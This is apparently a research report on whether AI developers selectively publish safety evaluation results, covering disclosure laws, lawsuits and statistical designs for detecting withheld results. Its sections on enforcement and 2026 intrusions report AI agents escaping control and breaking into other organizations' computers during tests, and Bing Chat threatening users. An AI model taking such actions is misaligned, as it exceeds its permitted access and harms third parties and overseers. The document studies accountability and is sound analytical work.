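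The public is entitled to much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary of the report only to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information. The European rules therefore resemble the confidential reporting of drug trials to the FDA more than a duty to publish results. The AI Office may know of an unfavourable result that is missing from the system card.

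The code also requires signatories to keep a detailed description of the evaluations they conduct under it, including the results, in case the AI Office asks for it. This record is more complete than a summary, but it could still omit exploratory tests that a developer doesn't consider part of its work under the code.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the final version uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. The act covers models developed, deployed or operating in New York, so a company based in California can fall under both states' laws.

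Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model, and large developers must add further disclosures and publish a safety framework. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models within 30 days of the end of each quarter, unless they agree on another reasonable schedule. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California.

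Large developers must also register with the state by 1 January 2027. Registration gives the state a list of the companies subject to the law, but not of the tests they have begun. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article on the financial technology news site The Paypers, describes a new research centre at Binghamton University that will conduct its own evaluations of advanced AI systems. If the centre publishes its results regardless of what it finds, readers will be able to compare them with the developers' own.

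The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026, before most of the duties had taken effect.

Illinois passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in 2026. It uses the same thresholds and adds an annual audit by an independent third party. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), the ban on false statements and the requirement to file company details begin in January 2027, but transparency reports and audits are not required until January 2028. Some summaries, including Mondaq's *Illinois SB 315*, give a single starting date of January 2027.

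The auditor checks whether a developer has complied with its safety framework. The full audit report goes to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and the public gets a redacted summary. An auditor with access to a developer's test records could compare them with what the developer published, much as FDA statisticians do for drug trials. But the framework determines which tests the developer has promised to run, so an auditor could find full compliance even if the framework leaves out the most worrying tests.

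### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed an accord on AI safety with President Trump. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as voluntary standards that commit the companies to "robust internal controls". The Associated Press reported at the time that the accord also covers an external auditor and a board committee.

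The accord creates no legal duty to publish evaluation results. A company could let an auditor see everything and still choose what to put in its system card. Trump also signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could end California's rules before researchers have many years of data.

| Regime | Who must report evaluations | Starting date | What the public gets | What officials get | Maximum penalty |
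|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary system cards | Nobody | None | What the developer chooses | What the developer chooses | None |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Summaries where necessary, under the code | Reports on each model under the code; documentation on request | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
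| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | January 2026 | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Summaries of assessments of internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | January 2027 | Transparency reports | Summaries of assessments of internal use | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | January 2028 for most duties | Assessment summaries and redacted audit summaries | Full audit reports and regular risk assessments | $3 million per violation |
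| White House accord | Nobody | Signed September 2026 | Nothing required | Nothing required | None |

### Enforcement up to the end of 2026

The Hugging Face attack led to the first lawsuit by a state over cyberattacks by AI agents. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened an investigation and then served OpenAI with a subpoena. His office was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California laws, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

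Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about the safety of its testing, and that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance. Neither is a direct claim for penalties under SB 53. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, far less than SB 53's maximum, along with court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

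Part of the dispute is about access to a complete record. California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give detailed information about every incident it knew of. It says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages about selected incidents. If this is accurate, the state knows that incidents occurred but lacks the full details, much like someone reading a trial registry without results.

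OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The 80 incidents are OpenAI's own count of losses of control, not of harmful attacks or withheld safety evaluations.

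Four advocacy groups sued five AI developers the same month. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and seeks court orders rather than penalties. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53.

These cases may make more documents public, since courts can order companies to hand over evidence. But the cases concern escapes and cyberattacks, and the evidence might not cover ordinary evaluations or companies that nobody sued.

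### Who could see a complete file

None of these regimes requires a complete file, meaning a record of every safety evaluation the developer began. The EU comes closest, because its AI Office can demand documentation of the evaluations that developers conduct under the rules. However, outsiders have no general right to read that documentation.

SB 53 exempts the summaries on internal use and the reports of critical incidents from California's public records law, so researchers could not get them through freedom-of-information requests, which is how Turner and colleagues got many of the FDA's reviews. Starting in 2027, the state will publish anonymized, combined information about incidents every year, but readers will not be able to match an incident to a particular model or system card. Illinois officials will receive full audit reports starting in 2028, but auditors may not include a full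 list of evaluations in them.

Employees could expose individual omissions, but their reports will not show how often developers withhold results. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the law to the attorney general. Such an employee who knew that a published summary misrepresented a test could therefore report it.

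How much the files contain will also depend on decisions regulators have not yet made. California has still to settle how detailed safety frameworks must be, according to *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). If the state required frameworks to name each planned evaluation, researchers could check the names against later system cards, even without seeing the unpublished results.

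The laws create several possible comparisons. Researchers could compare system cards from before and after January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, or before and after the audits begin in Illinois. In the EU, they could compare the year between the start of the duty and the start of enforcement with the period after it. Models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations are subject to the EU's rules on systemic risk but not to the American laws, and SB 53 sets different duties for companies above and below $500 million in revenue. However, the largest developers fall under several regimes at once and usually publish one system card for all markets, so few of them can serve as an unaffected comparison group. The thresholds may also change, because California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update them.

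## Evidence of selective reporting by AI developers

Without a complete file of developers' safety evaluations, nobody has measured how much a result affects its chance of publication. Researchers and journalists have found weaker evidence of selective reporting. It shows developers leaving information out, publishing it late, or publishing too little for readers to judge the result. Haste, cost or secrecy can cause any of these. To show selective publication or selective outcome reporting, the evidence must also show that the developer decided what to publish because of what it had found.

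Readers can also infer little about safety evaluations from evidence about capability scores, because developers want high scores in mathematics or coding, which they advertise, but low scores on tests of bioweapons knowledge.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that the site's operators let some developers privately test several unreleased variants of a model and publish only the score of the one they chose.

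To find the hidden variants, the researchers collected about 5,800 of these contests from the site between January and March 2025, including the models' answers about their own identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in March alone, just before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google over the three months. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for vision models. They found no private variants from academic laboratories and suspect that only some developers knew they could test this way.

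The paper acknowledges that eight of its 13 researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The researchers ran their own experiment to see how much developers could gain from private testing. In March 2025, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

Each score had a margin of error of about ±21 points. If that is the usual 95% interval, the standard error was about 11 points, and the scores of two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. A gap of 17 points is therefore not unusual, but a developer that could withhold the lower score would still have gained from reporting only the higher one. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That gap is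 about twice its standard error, so the higher-scoring version was probably better.

### The best of 27 scores

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants and publishes the highest score. A single variant has a 2.5% chance of scoring more than 1.96 standard errors too high. The chance that at least one of 27 does so is

1 − 0.975²⁷ = 0.50

On average, the highest of the 27 scores is 2.0 standard errors too high. The table gives this average for other numbers of variants and converts it to points using the standard error from Cohere's experiment.

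| Equally good variants tested | Average error of the highest score (standard errors) | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 24 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few variants. Singh and colleagues suggest limiting developers to, for example, three private variants at a time, which would still allow an average error of 9 points. They also want the site to publish every score permanently, which would let readers see how many variants a developer had tried.

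Real variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead reflects a better model. If the true scores also varied with a standard deviation of 11 points, the highest of 27 scores would be about 31 points above the average, and about half of that lead would be real. Choosing a better model is ordinary product development. The published score is misleading only to the extent that the lead is due to luck, or if the developer releases a different version from the one users rated. Singh and colleagues note that the site did not guarantee that the two versions were the same.

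The same distinction applies to their simulations. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Even the smaller gain implies that the simulated scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than the noise in the real experiment. If the simulations had a similar amount of noise, only about 8 of the 50 points would be due to luck.

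The site's operators disputed the study, replying that every developer was welcome to submit more models and that it made no sense to show scores for unreleased models that the public could not try. The first point resolves the charge of unfairness, at least if every developer knew about private testing, but neither point removes the statistical error. Votes cast after release can reduce that error because they were not used to choose the variant. If the chosen variant collects four new votes for every vote from the private test, and the site pools them all, an error of 22 points will shrink to about 4.

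Singh and colleagues never saw the private variants' scores, so they could not check whether Meta published its best one. They documented that Meta left scores unpublished and could choose which variant to publish based on the results. Their experiment shows that choosing this way can raise the published score.

### A comparison across benchmarks

An inflated score on one leaderboard need not mean that developers' scores are inflated everywhere. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for inflation across many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Their statistical model gives each AI model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

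expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The researchers fitted this formula to many scores at once, which let them compare models tested on different benchmarks.

The researchers called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers had ever publicly reported a score on it. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, to keep the difficulty similar, and estimated each model's capability once from nine optimized-for benchmarks and once from ten others. If developers had trained their models for the benchmarks they report, or reported only flattering scores, the estimate from the optimized-for benchmarks should be higher.

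It was 0.12 units higher. Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals two to three months of progress. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers repeatedly split the benchmarks at random and compared the two halves. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, depending on which benchmark they used to fix the scale, and averaged 0.22. The researchers found no significant evidence of optimization or strategic reporting.

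The test makes an average exaggeration worth a year of progress unlikely, but it doesn't rule out one worth six months. A p-value of 0.22 for a gap of 0.12 implies a standard error of roughly 0.10 to 0.16, depending on whether the test counted gaps in both directions. The data would then be compatible with a gap of up to 0.3 or 0.4 units, or seven to nine months of progress.

The study is also poorly suited to detecting selective reporting. Epoch AI, which conducted the study, ran some of the evaluations itself, and a developer's decision about what to publish cannot change those scores. The researchers also avoided collecting data on systems heavily optimized for one benchmark, which makes sense for measuring general capability but excludes some of the most likely cases of inflated scores.

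Selection by individual companies could cancel out as well. Suppose one developer's models excel at coding and another's at interpreting images, and each company reports only its strength. Both benchmarks will count as optimized-for, and each company's high score will offset the other's low one. Ho and colleagues found signs of such specialization. Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark, but several scored lower than predicted on an image benchmark where Google's Gemini models exceeded predictions.

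Google DeepMind funded the study, and two of its employees co-wrote it. The code is public, so others can repeat the test. Almost all of the benchmarks measure general abilities (one, Cybench, tests hacking skills), so the result provides almost no evidence about safety evaluations.

### Choosing the prompt

A developer can also improve a score by choosing how to run the test. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) studied this for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search or sort it by meaning. Many of these models take a short instruction describing the task. The usual benchmark tests each model with one instruction per task, which the developer may supply.

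The researchers tested six models on 11 tasks, using about 40 reasonable instructions per task that three language models had written. They checked where each published score fell among the results. A published score would be above the median half the time if the developer chose an instruction without looking at its score, and 75% of the time if the developer tried two and reported the better score. The published scores tended to be above the median for most of the models.

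Choosing instructions by their scores would produce this pattern, but there is also an innocent explanation. Developers may train a model with instructions worded in a certain way, and it may then work best with that wording, whether or not anyone compared scores. On three tasks, the published scores for a group of models called BGE were also near the bottom of the range, which a developer trying to flatter its models would have avoided. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen say the practice need not be deliberate, since a developer may simply report the instruction that worked best during development.

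The choice of instructions can change a ranking. The largest BGE model rose from fifth place to third when it used its best instructions and the others kept their usual ones. All six models were small, though, and large chatbots may be more or less sensitive to wording.

A developer could use the same freedom in a safety evaluation to get a low score. If it tried several ways of prompting a model to explain a dangerous procedure and reported only the least successful, the model would look safer than it is. Readers could detect this only if the developer described every method it tried.

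### What developers leave out about social impacts

The largest comparison of developers' reports with outside evaluations concerns social impacts. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 183 later sources. Outsiders produced 152 of the later sources entirely, developers produced 13, and 18 contained developers' results for both their own and other companies' models.

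The researchers scored each report on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A score of 0 meant the report had no evaluation of the topic, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 a result with enough detail to interpret. Developers' evaluations of their own models averaged 0.72, compared with 2.62 for outsiders' evaluations.

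Much of this gap comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside evaluations by topic, so they included a paper on bias because it evaluated bias, but they included a developer's release report whether or not it mentioned bias. If developers and outsiders both evaluated bias in a quarter of their reports, always in full detail, the developers would average 0.75 and the outsiders, found by this method, would average 3. The comparison shows that detailed evaluations were possible, but it exaggerates how much more careful outsiders are.

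Comparing one company's reports over time avoids this problem. Meta's reports on bias scored 3 for its first two Llama models, 1 for Llama 3, 0 for two releases after that, and 1 for Llama 4. Meta could therefore report on bias in detail, but stopped doing so. Reporting on environmental costs also declined across the industry after the third quarter of 2023, although Meta continued to report them in detail.

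Reuel and colleagues also interviewed people at companies and non-profit developers. One company interviewee said that companies report nothing about environmental costs because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that political pressure had led their company to play down bias. A third blamed poor reporting on the lack of good evaluation methods. This explanation is more plausible for content moderation than for a topic that companies used to report on well.

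The scores show that companies omit information or report it vaguely. The interviews suggest that companies sometimes avoid topics where they expect a bad result, which is close to choosing what to publish based on the results. However, the researchers interviewed only a few people, all anonymous, and did not treat them as representative. The study also did not cover dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons.

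### Results before and after safeguards

A developer can test a model's dangerous knowledge before or after training it to refuse harmful requests. A model that can answer 60% of a set of dangerous questions but refuses 90% of them will score 6%, the same as a model that never refuses but can answer only 6%. The difference matters because users can sometimes bypass or remove safeguards.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) reviews several developers' disclosures, mostly about models released in 2024.

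| Developer and model | Tests before safeguards | Tests after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Detailed results | Detailed results |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Whether models crossed set thresholds | None reported |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | None reported | Reported, without refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 (chemical and biological risks) | One sentence that did not specify which version | Same sentence |
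| Alibaba, Qwen 2 | None reported | Brief results on some harmful requests |
| DeepSeek, V3 | None reported | None reported |

The review found that every developer except OpenAI omitted information and that several were vague. It did not find that developers consistently reported results for the more reassuring version of a model. Google published results only for the version with safeguards, which should look safer, but Anthropic published results for a "low-refusal" version. Anthropic did not say how often this version still refused, so its tests may have missed some dangerous knowledge.

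Google's omission was more serious because customers could fine-tune Gemini 1.5, which Bowen and colleagues say made its safeguards trivial to remove. Readers had no result showing how dangerous a fine-tuned version could be. But the review could not establish whether Google had tested this, so the omission is not evidence that Google decided what to publish based on the results.

### Chemical and biological tests

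By the spring of 2025, the most detailed system cards contained many test results but often too little information to interpret them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three of these cards, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with STREAM, a checklist of what outsiders need to know about a test. Two of the researchers judged most of the tests independently, all three then settled disagreements, and the companies could object before publication.

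Seven of the 23 criteria were not met, even partly, by any report. No report gave an example question, fully described how the testers had tried to draw out the model's abilities, or stated what result would have proved its conclusions wrong. Anthropic described one private set of 33 questions only as covering biological weapons and steps in making them, so readers could not judge how hard the questions were.

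Google's report showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had improved on earlier Gemini models but omitted human experts' scores, which made the model look less capable than it was. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. On one test, the experts had faced a harder version.

Some omissions had less suspicious causes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, which suggested no progress. The company had asked each model to pick one correct answer. When the test's creators required models to find all the correct answers, as they recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. But they published this method only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have ignored it to hide the improvement.

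The three reports provide strong evidence of omission and vagueness, but little evidence that companies chose what to report based on the results, because Reed and colleagues could see only the tests that companies chose to describe. STREAM also did not exist when the companies wrote the reports, so a low score doesn't mean they broke a standard they had agreed to. However, the researchers picked unusually detailed reports, and some other companies published too little about these risks to compare.

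### Late reports

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card. Nolan and Kahn reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025) that Google promised one on 2 April but had not published it by 9 April. The company said it had tested the model before release, so at least some results already existed. The version of the report that Reed and colleagues reviewed came out on 27 June, about three months after the launch, though Google may have published a shorter version earlier.

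OpenAI also published the card for its Deep Research system weeks after release. Both cases clearly involve delay, but to show that the results caused it, a researcher would need to compare many releases and find that worrying results took longer to appear, as Dwan and colleagues found for non-significant research. The missing comparison with human experts makes Google's case more suspicious, but companies also publish late because staff are busy or a launch is moved to an earlier date.

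Delayed reporting can hide a bad result while customers are deciding whether to adopt a model. In the first week after Gemini 2.5 Pro's release, Google had published claims about the model's abilities but no account of its dangers. By the time a full report appears, many customers have already built products around a model, and journalists are covering the next one.

### Intrusions during evaluations in 2026

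In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed intrusions into three organizations during tests dating back to April. In September, Google confirmed an intrusion during a test in May, after a press report about it.

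The time between an intrusion and its disclosure includes both the time the developer takes to notice what happened and the time it then takes to decide to tell the public. Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely cause, so the first few days of OpenAI's delay reflect poor monitoring rather than a decision to stay silent. Anthropic's and Google's delays lasted months, but the dates of the intrusions alone are not enough to determine how much of that time passed after the companies knew.

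Google's case comes closest to withholding, because the public first learned of the intrusion from the press. But it does not prove that Google chose whether to disclose based on the result. Google might have been planning an announcement, or might have thought the incident too minor to mention. A stronger test would need internal records showing when staff recognized each intrusion and why they did or did not report it.

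The known cases probably also understate the usual delay, because they exclude intrusions that developers have not yet disclosed. If one company discloses every intrusion after a month and another waits two years, a count of 2026 intrusions made at the end of that year will include the first company's from January through November and none of the second's.

### Testimony about unpublished research

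Insiders can describe decisions that published reports do not reveal. An online essay, *On closed-door AI safety research*, gathers accounts from current and former staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its author is confident that all three keep some safety research private, but much less sure why they do.

People who have worked at OpenAI give conflicting accounts of its publication practices. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that the company had not published most of its safety work. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said it had published most of its work on risks to human survival, though he thought colleagues might face more resistance than he did. Steven Adler, a former employee, recalled resistance on several projects that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. That difficulty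 would hold back unfavourable findings in particular, even if nobody tried to hide them.

The essay also cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* article reporting that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month wait for "strategic" papers on generative AI. Former researchers said the company had become especially reluctant to publish work that could help competitors or make Gemini look worse than rival models. This is the most direct testimony that a developer chose what to publish based on the results, because it links the decision to how the findings would reflect on the company's product.

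Two Anthropic researchers described fewer restrictions. They said staff were generally free to publish safety research but did not publish everything, partly because writing a paper takes time. If researchers spend that time on their most interesting findings, null results will go unpublished even if no company policy restricts them, as happened when academics failed to write up their survey experiments.

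*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives an earlier example. In 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them. Microsoft worked on the problem but never published a report on its cause. Casper and colleagues argue that publishing one would have helped other researchers but was not in Microsoft's interest. The public already knew about the behaviour, so Microsoft withheld an explanation rather than an unfavourable test result.

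Some secrecy is reasonable. For example, a company may endanger the public by publishing a way to bypass a released model's safeguards. But that risk does not justify withholding a paper because it makes a product look bad.

Most of this testimony concerns research papers rather than the evaluations that belong in a system card. It also comes from a few people who chose to speak or whom the essay's author happened to ask. Their accounts make it likely that some developers have considered how a finding would look before deciding whether to publish it, but they can't be used to estimate how often bad evaluation results go unreported.

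## Applying the medical and social-science designs to AI developers

The four designs from medicine and social science could in principle show how often AI developers withhold bad results, but researchers developed them for studies that are much more alike than AI evaluations are.

### A complete file of evaluations

No outsider has complete records of a developer's safety evaluations, but developers keep records of the tests they run. In the closest feasible study, embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's) would check each test recorded for a release against the system card.

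The small number of AI developers matters less here than in the other designs, because researchers can compare results within one company. Suppose the records behind a developer's recent releases contain 60 evaluations, 40 reassuring and 20 worrying, and the system cards report 30 of the reassuring ones and 8 of the worrying ones. Reassuring results were 1.9 times as likely to be published (75% against 40%). If the evaluations were independent, chance would produce a difference this large only about 1% of the time. Results from tests of the same model tend to be correlated, so the evidence would be weaker.

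Researchers would first have to decide what counts as one evaluation. Turner and colleagues could count drug trials because each trial has a protocol, a beginning and an end. An AI developer may run the same test on dozens of versions of a model during training, with several prompts each time, and nobody would expect a system card to report every run. One workable rule is to count each test once per release, using the result from the version closest to the one released and the prompts that produced the best performance.

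Researchers would also need someone to judge which results were worrying. The FDA did this for drug trials, but AI developers design many of their own tests and decide what score would be dangerous. Outside specialists could classify the results instead, without knowing which ones the developer had published.

Some results are both good and bad news for the developer. A high score on a hacking test helps sell a model to security firms but also suggests that the model could help criminals. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic announced a large jump in the hacking ability of its Mythos model before releasing it. A researcher who classed that result as unfavourable would count the announcement as candour, although it also advertised the model. The tests best suited to detecting selective publication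 are those where a high score has little commercial value, such as tests of whether a model deceives its users.

### Before and after a disclosure law

AI models improve so quickly that those released after a law such as California's are much more capable than those released before it, and more capable models are likely to produce more worrying results.

A change in the mix of results can mislead in two directions at once, even if developers' behaviour stays the same. Suppose developers always publish 90% of reassuring results and 45% of worrying ones, and the worrying share of all results rises from 20% to 50% as models improve. Developers will seem more secretive because the share of evaluations they publish will fall from 81% to about 68%. They will also seem more candid, because the worrying share of published results will rise from 11% to 33%.

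A researcher with a complete file could avoid this by comparing publication probabilities for results of the same kind, as Phillips and colleagues did for drug trials. Without one, the closest feasible study would score the system cards, for instance by checking whether each gives full results for a fixed list of dangerous-capability tests. This would measure how much developers report, which a law might change, but not whether they choose what to report based on the results.

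The study would also need a comparison group of exempt developers. Most of these are smaller or train less capable models, and there are few developers, exempt or not.

### How large a change could researchers detect?

A study might compare 16 developers, eight covered by a new law and eight exempt, each with five releases after the law takes effect. For each release, the researcher records whether the system card gives full results for the listed tests. Each group has 40 releases, but they provide less information than 40 independent releases would, because a developer that reports fully once will probably do so again.

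Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, give some evidence of such habits. They compared the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that its style clustered by developer, while a model's popularity told them almost nothing about how thorough the documentation was. They did not estimate the correlation this calculation needs, so the value of 0.5 used here is an assumption. With that correlation,

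effective releases per group = 40 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5) = 40 / 3 = 13.3

If about half of all cards report fully, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 13.3) = 0.194

The comparison has at least an 80% chance of finding a significant difference only if the true difference is at least 2.8 standard errors, which is the significance threshold of 1.96 plus a margin of 0.84. With a standard error of 0.194, the smallest detectable difference is 2.8 × 0.194 = 0.54, or 54 percentage points.

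A rise of 54 points from a base of 50% is impossible. The formula overstates the required rise because it assumes that both groups vary as much as they would at 50%, whereas rates near 100% vary less. Correcting for this lowers the required rise to 43 to 46 points, depending on the test, so the law would have to raise full reporting from 50% to at least 93%. In Zou and colleagues' data, publication of non-positive trials rose by 34 points after the 2007 drug law, and this study would probably miss a change of that size.

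| Developers per group | Releases per developer | Effective releases per group | Smallest detectable difference (simple formula) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 13.3 | 54 points |
| 8 | 20 | 15.2 | 51 points |
| 20 | 5 | 33.3 | 34 points |
| 59 | 5 | 98.3 | 20 points |

Waiting for more releases barely helps, because even an unlimited number from eight developers would provide no more information than 16 independent releases. A researcher would need 59 developers in each group to detect a difference of 20 points, far more than the number that train the most capable models.

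Comparing each developer with its own past can detect smaller differences. If the correlation comes entirely from lasting differences between companies, subtracting a developer's average before the law from its average afterwards removes those differences. With five releases before the law and five after, the smallest detectable difference falls to about 31 points. But companies change their habits, as Meta did when it stopped reporting on bias in detail, and the more they change, the less this subtraction helps.

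### Results published by choice and results published regardless

The nudge units and Registered Reports supplied results that had to be published regardless of what they showed. No AI developer works under such a rule, but Anthropic is setting up something close to it for outside evaluators. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the system will have three levels of review. At the lowest level, evaluators such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and may publish without Anthropic's approval. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is so far the only evaluator at the top level, with access close to an employee's.

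Researchers could compare how often worrying findings appear in reports that need Anthropic's permission to be published and in reports that don't. A lower rate in the reports that need permission might mean that Anthropic had blocked some of them, but it might also mean that evaluators with less access find less, or that biological risks differ from the risks METR studies. The comparison would be fairer if evaluators from two levels carried out the same narrow review. More simply, the evaluators at the lowest level could publish how many reviews they finished and how often Anthropic refused permission.

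A second version of the design would compare system cards with outsiders' tests of the same models. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) registered a plan before running 60,112 scored tests on six leading models, covering bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). When outsiders and the developer run the same test on the same model, any gap in the scores cannot be due to a difference between models.

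A difference in method can make an outsider's score differ from the developer's. Gringras found that turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. One model that scored 90% on a bias test could score 99% on the same questions with the answer options removed. An outsider who got a score ten points below the developer's might therefore have found only a difference in format. System cards do not always describe the format well enough for an outsider to copy it.

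### Statistical tests on reported scores

Funnel plots and selection models need each result to be an estimated effect with a standard error. An AI test usually gives a percentage of correct or safe answers, and no percentage naturally means "no effect". Scores on different tests are also hard to compare, since 60% on one may be more alarming than 80% on another. Gringras tried to combine four safety tests into one measure and estimated its reliability at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The margin of error, from 0 to 0.88, was too wide to show whether the four tests measured anything in common.

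Standard errors are easier to recover. Reed and colleagues found variants of the same virology test in all three system cards they examined, but only Google's gave confidence intervals for it. Readers can often estimate a missing interval from the number of questions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the AAIMES Network, an international group of government bodies that evaluate AI, gives an example in which a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and the 95% confidence interval for its score is 74% to 89%.

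AI evaluations also have no common threshold like 1.96. A caliper test could instead use the developers' own limits. If a safety framework treated scores above 60% on some test as dangerous, a surplus of published results just below 60% would be suspicious. But few frameworks name such scores, and a developer may keep adding safeguards until its model passes, which would produce the same surplus without selective publication. If some developers prefer to publish high scores and others low ones, as they might on a hacking test, a funnel plot could be symmetrical despite the selection.

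Randomized trials are the exception because they compare people who use an AI system with people who do not, which yields ordinary effect sizes and p-values. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists selective reporting as a threat to such trials and gives the example of a team that runs three and publishes only the one with a positive result. Once researchers have published enough of these trials, the standard tests should work on them about as well as they do in medicine.

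### What developers may reasonably withhold

All four designs treat a missing result as a possible sign of selection, but some AI results contain details that would be dangerous to publish. AAIMES Network recommends openness by default, with three exceptions: test questions that would help someone build a weapon or attack computers, methods of getting around a model's safeguards, and questions that would become useless if future models trained on them. In these cases, it recommends that evaluators still publish how they created and checked the questions, perhaps with invented examples. The network also suggests giving trusted bodies such as governments more detail than the public, and giving developers whatever they need to fix the model.

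These exceptions mostly concern how a test works, so they rarely justify hiding that a test took place or how it came out. A developer could report that its model had exceeded a danger threshold on a biology test without publishing the questions. The main objection is that criminals may learn from the result which model to use. This objection is strongest when a model is about to be released with weak safeguards, which is also when the public most needs the result. The developer could tell a regulator at once, delay publishing the result until it had fixed the weakness, and meanwhile publish the number of results it was withholding. Researchers need only that number to count missing studies, and it seems unlikely to help criminals.

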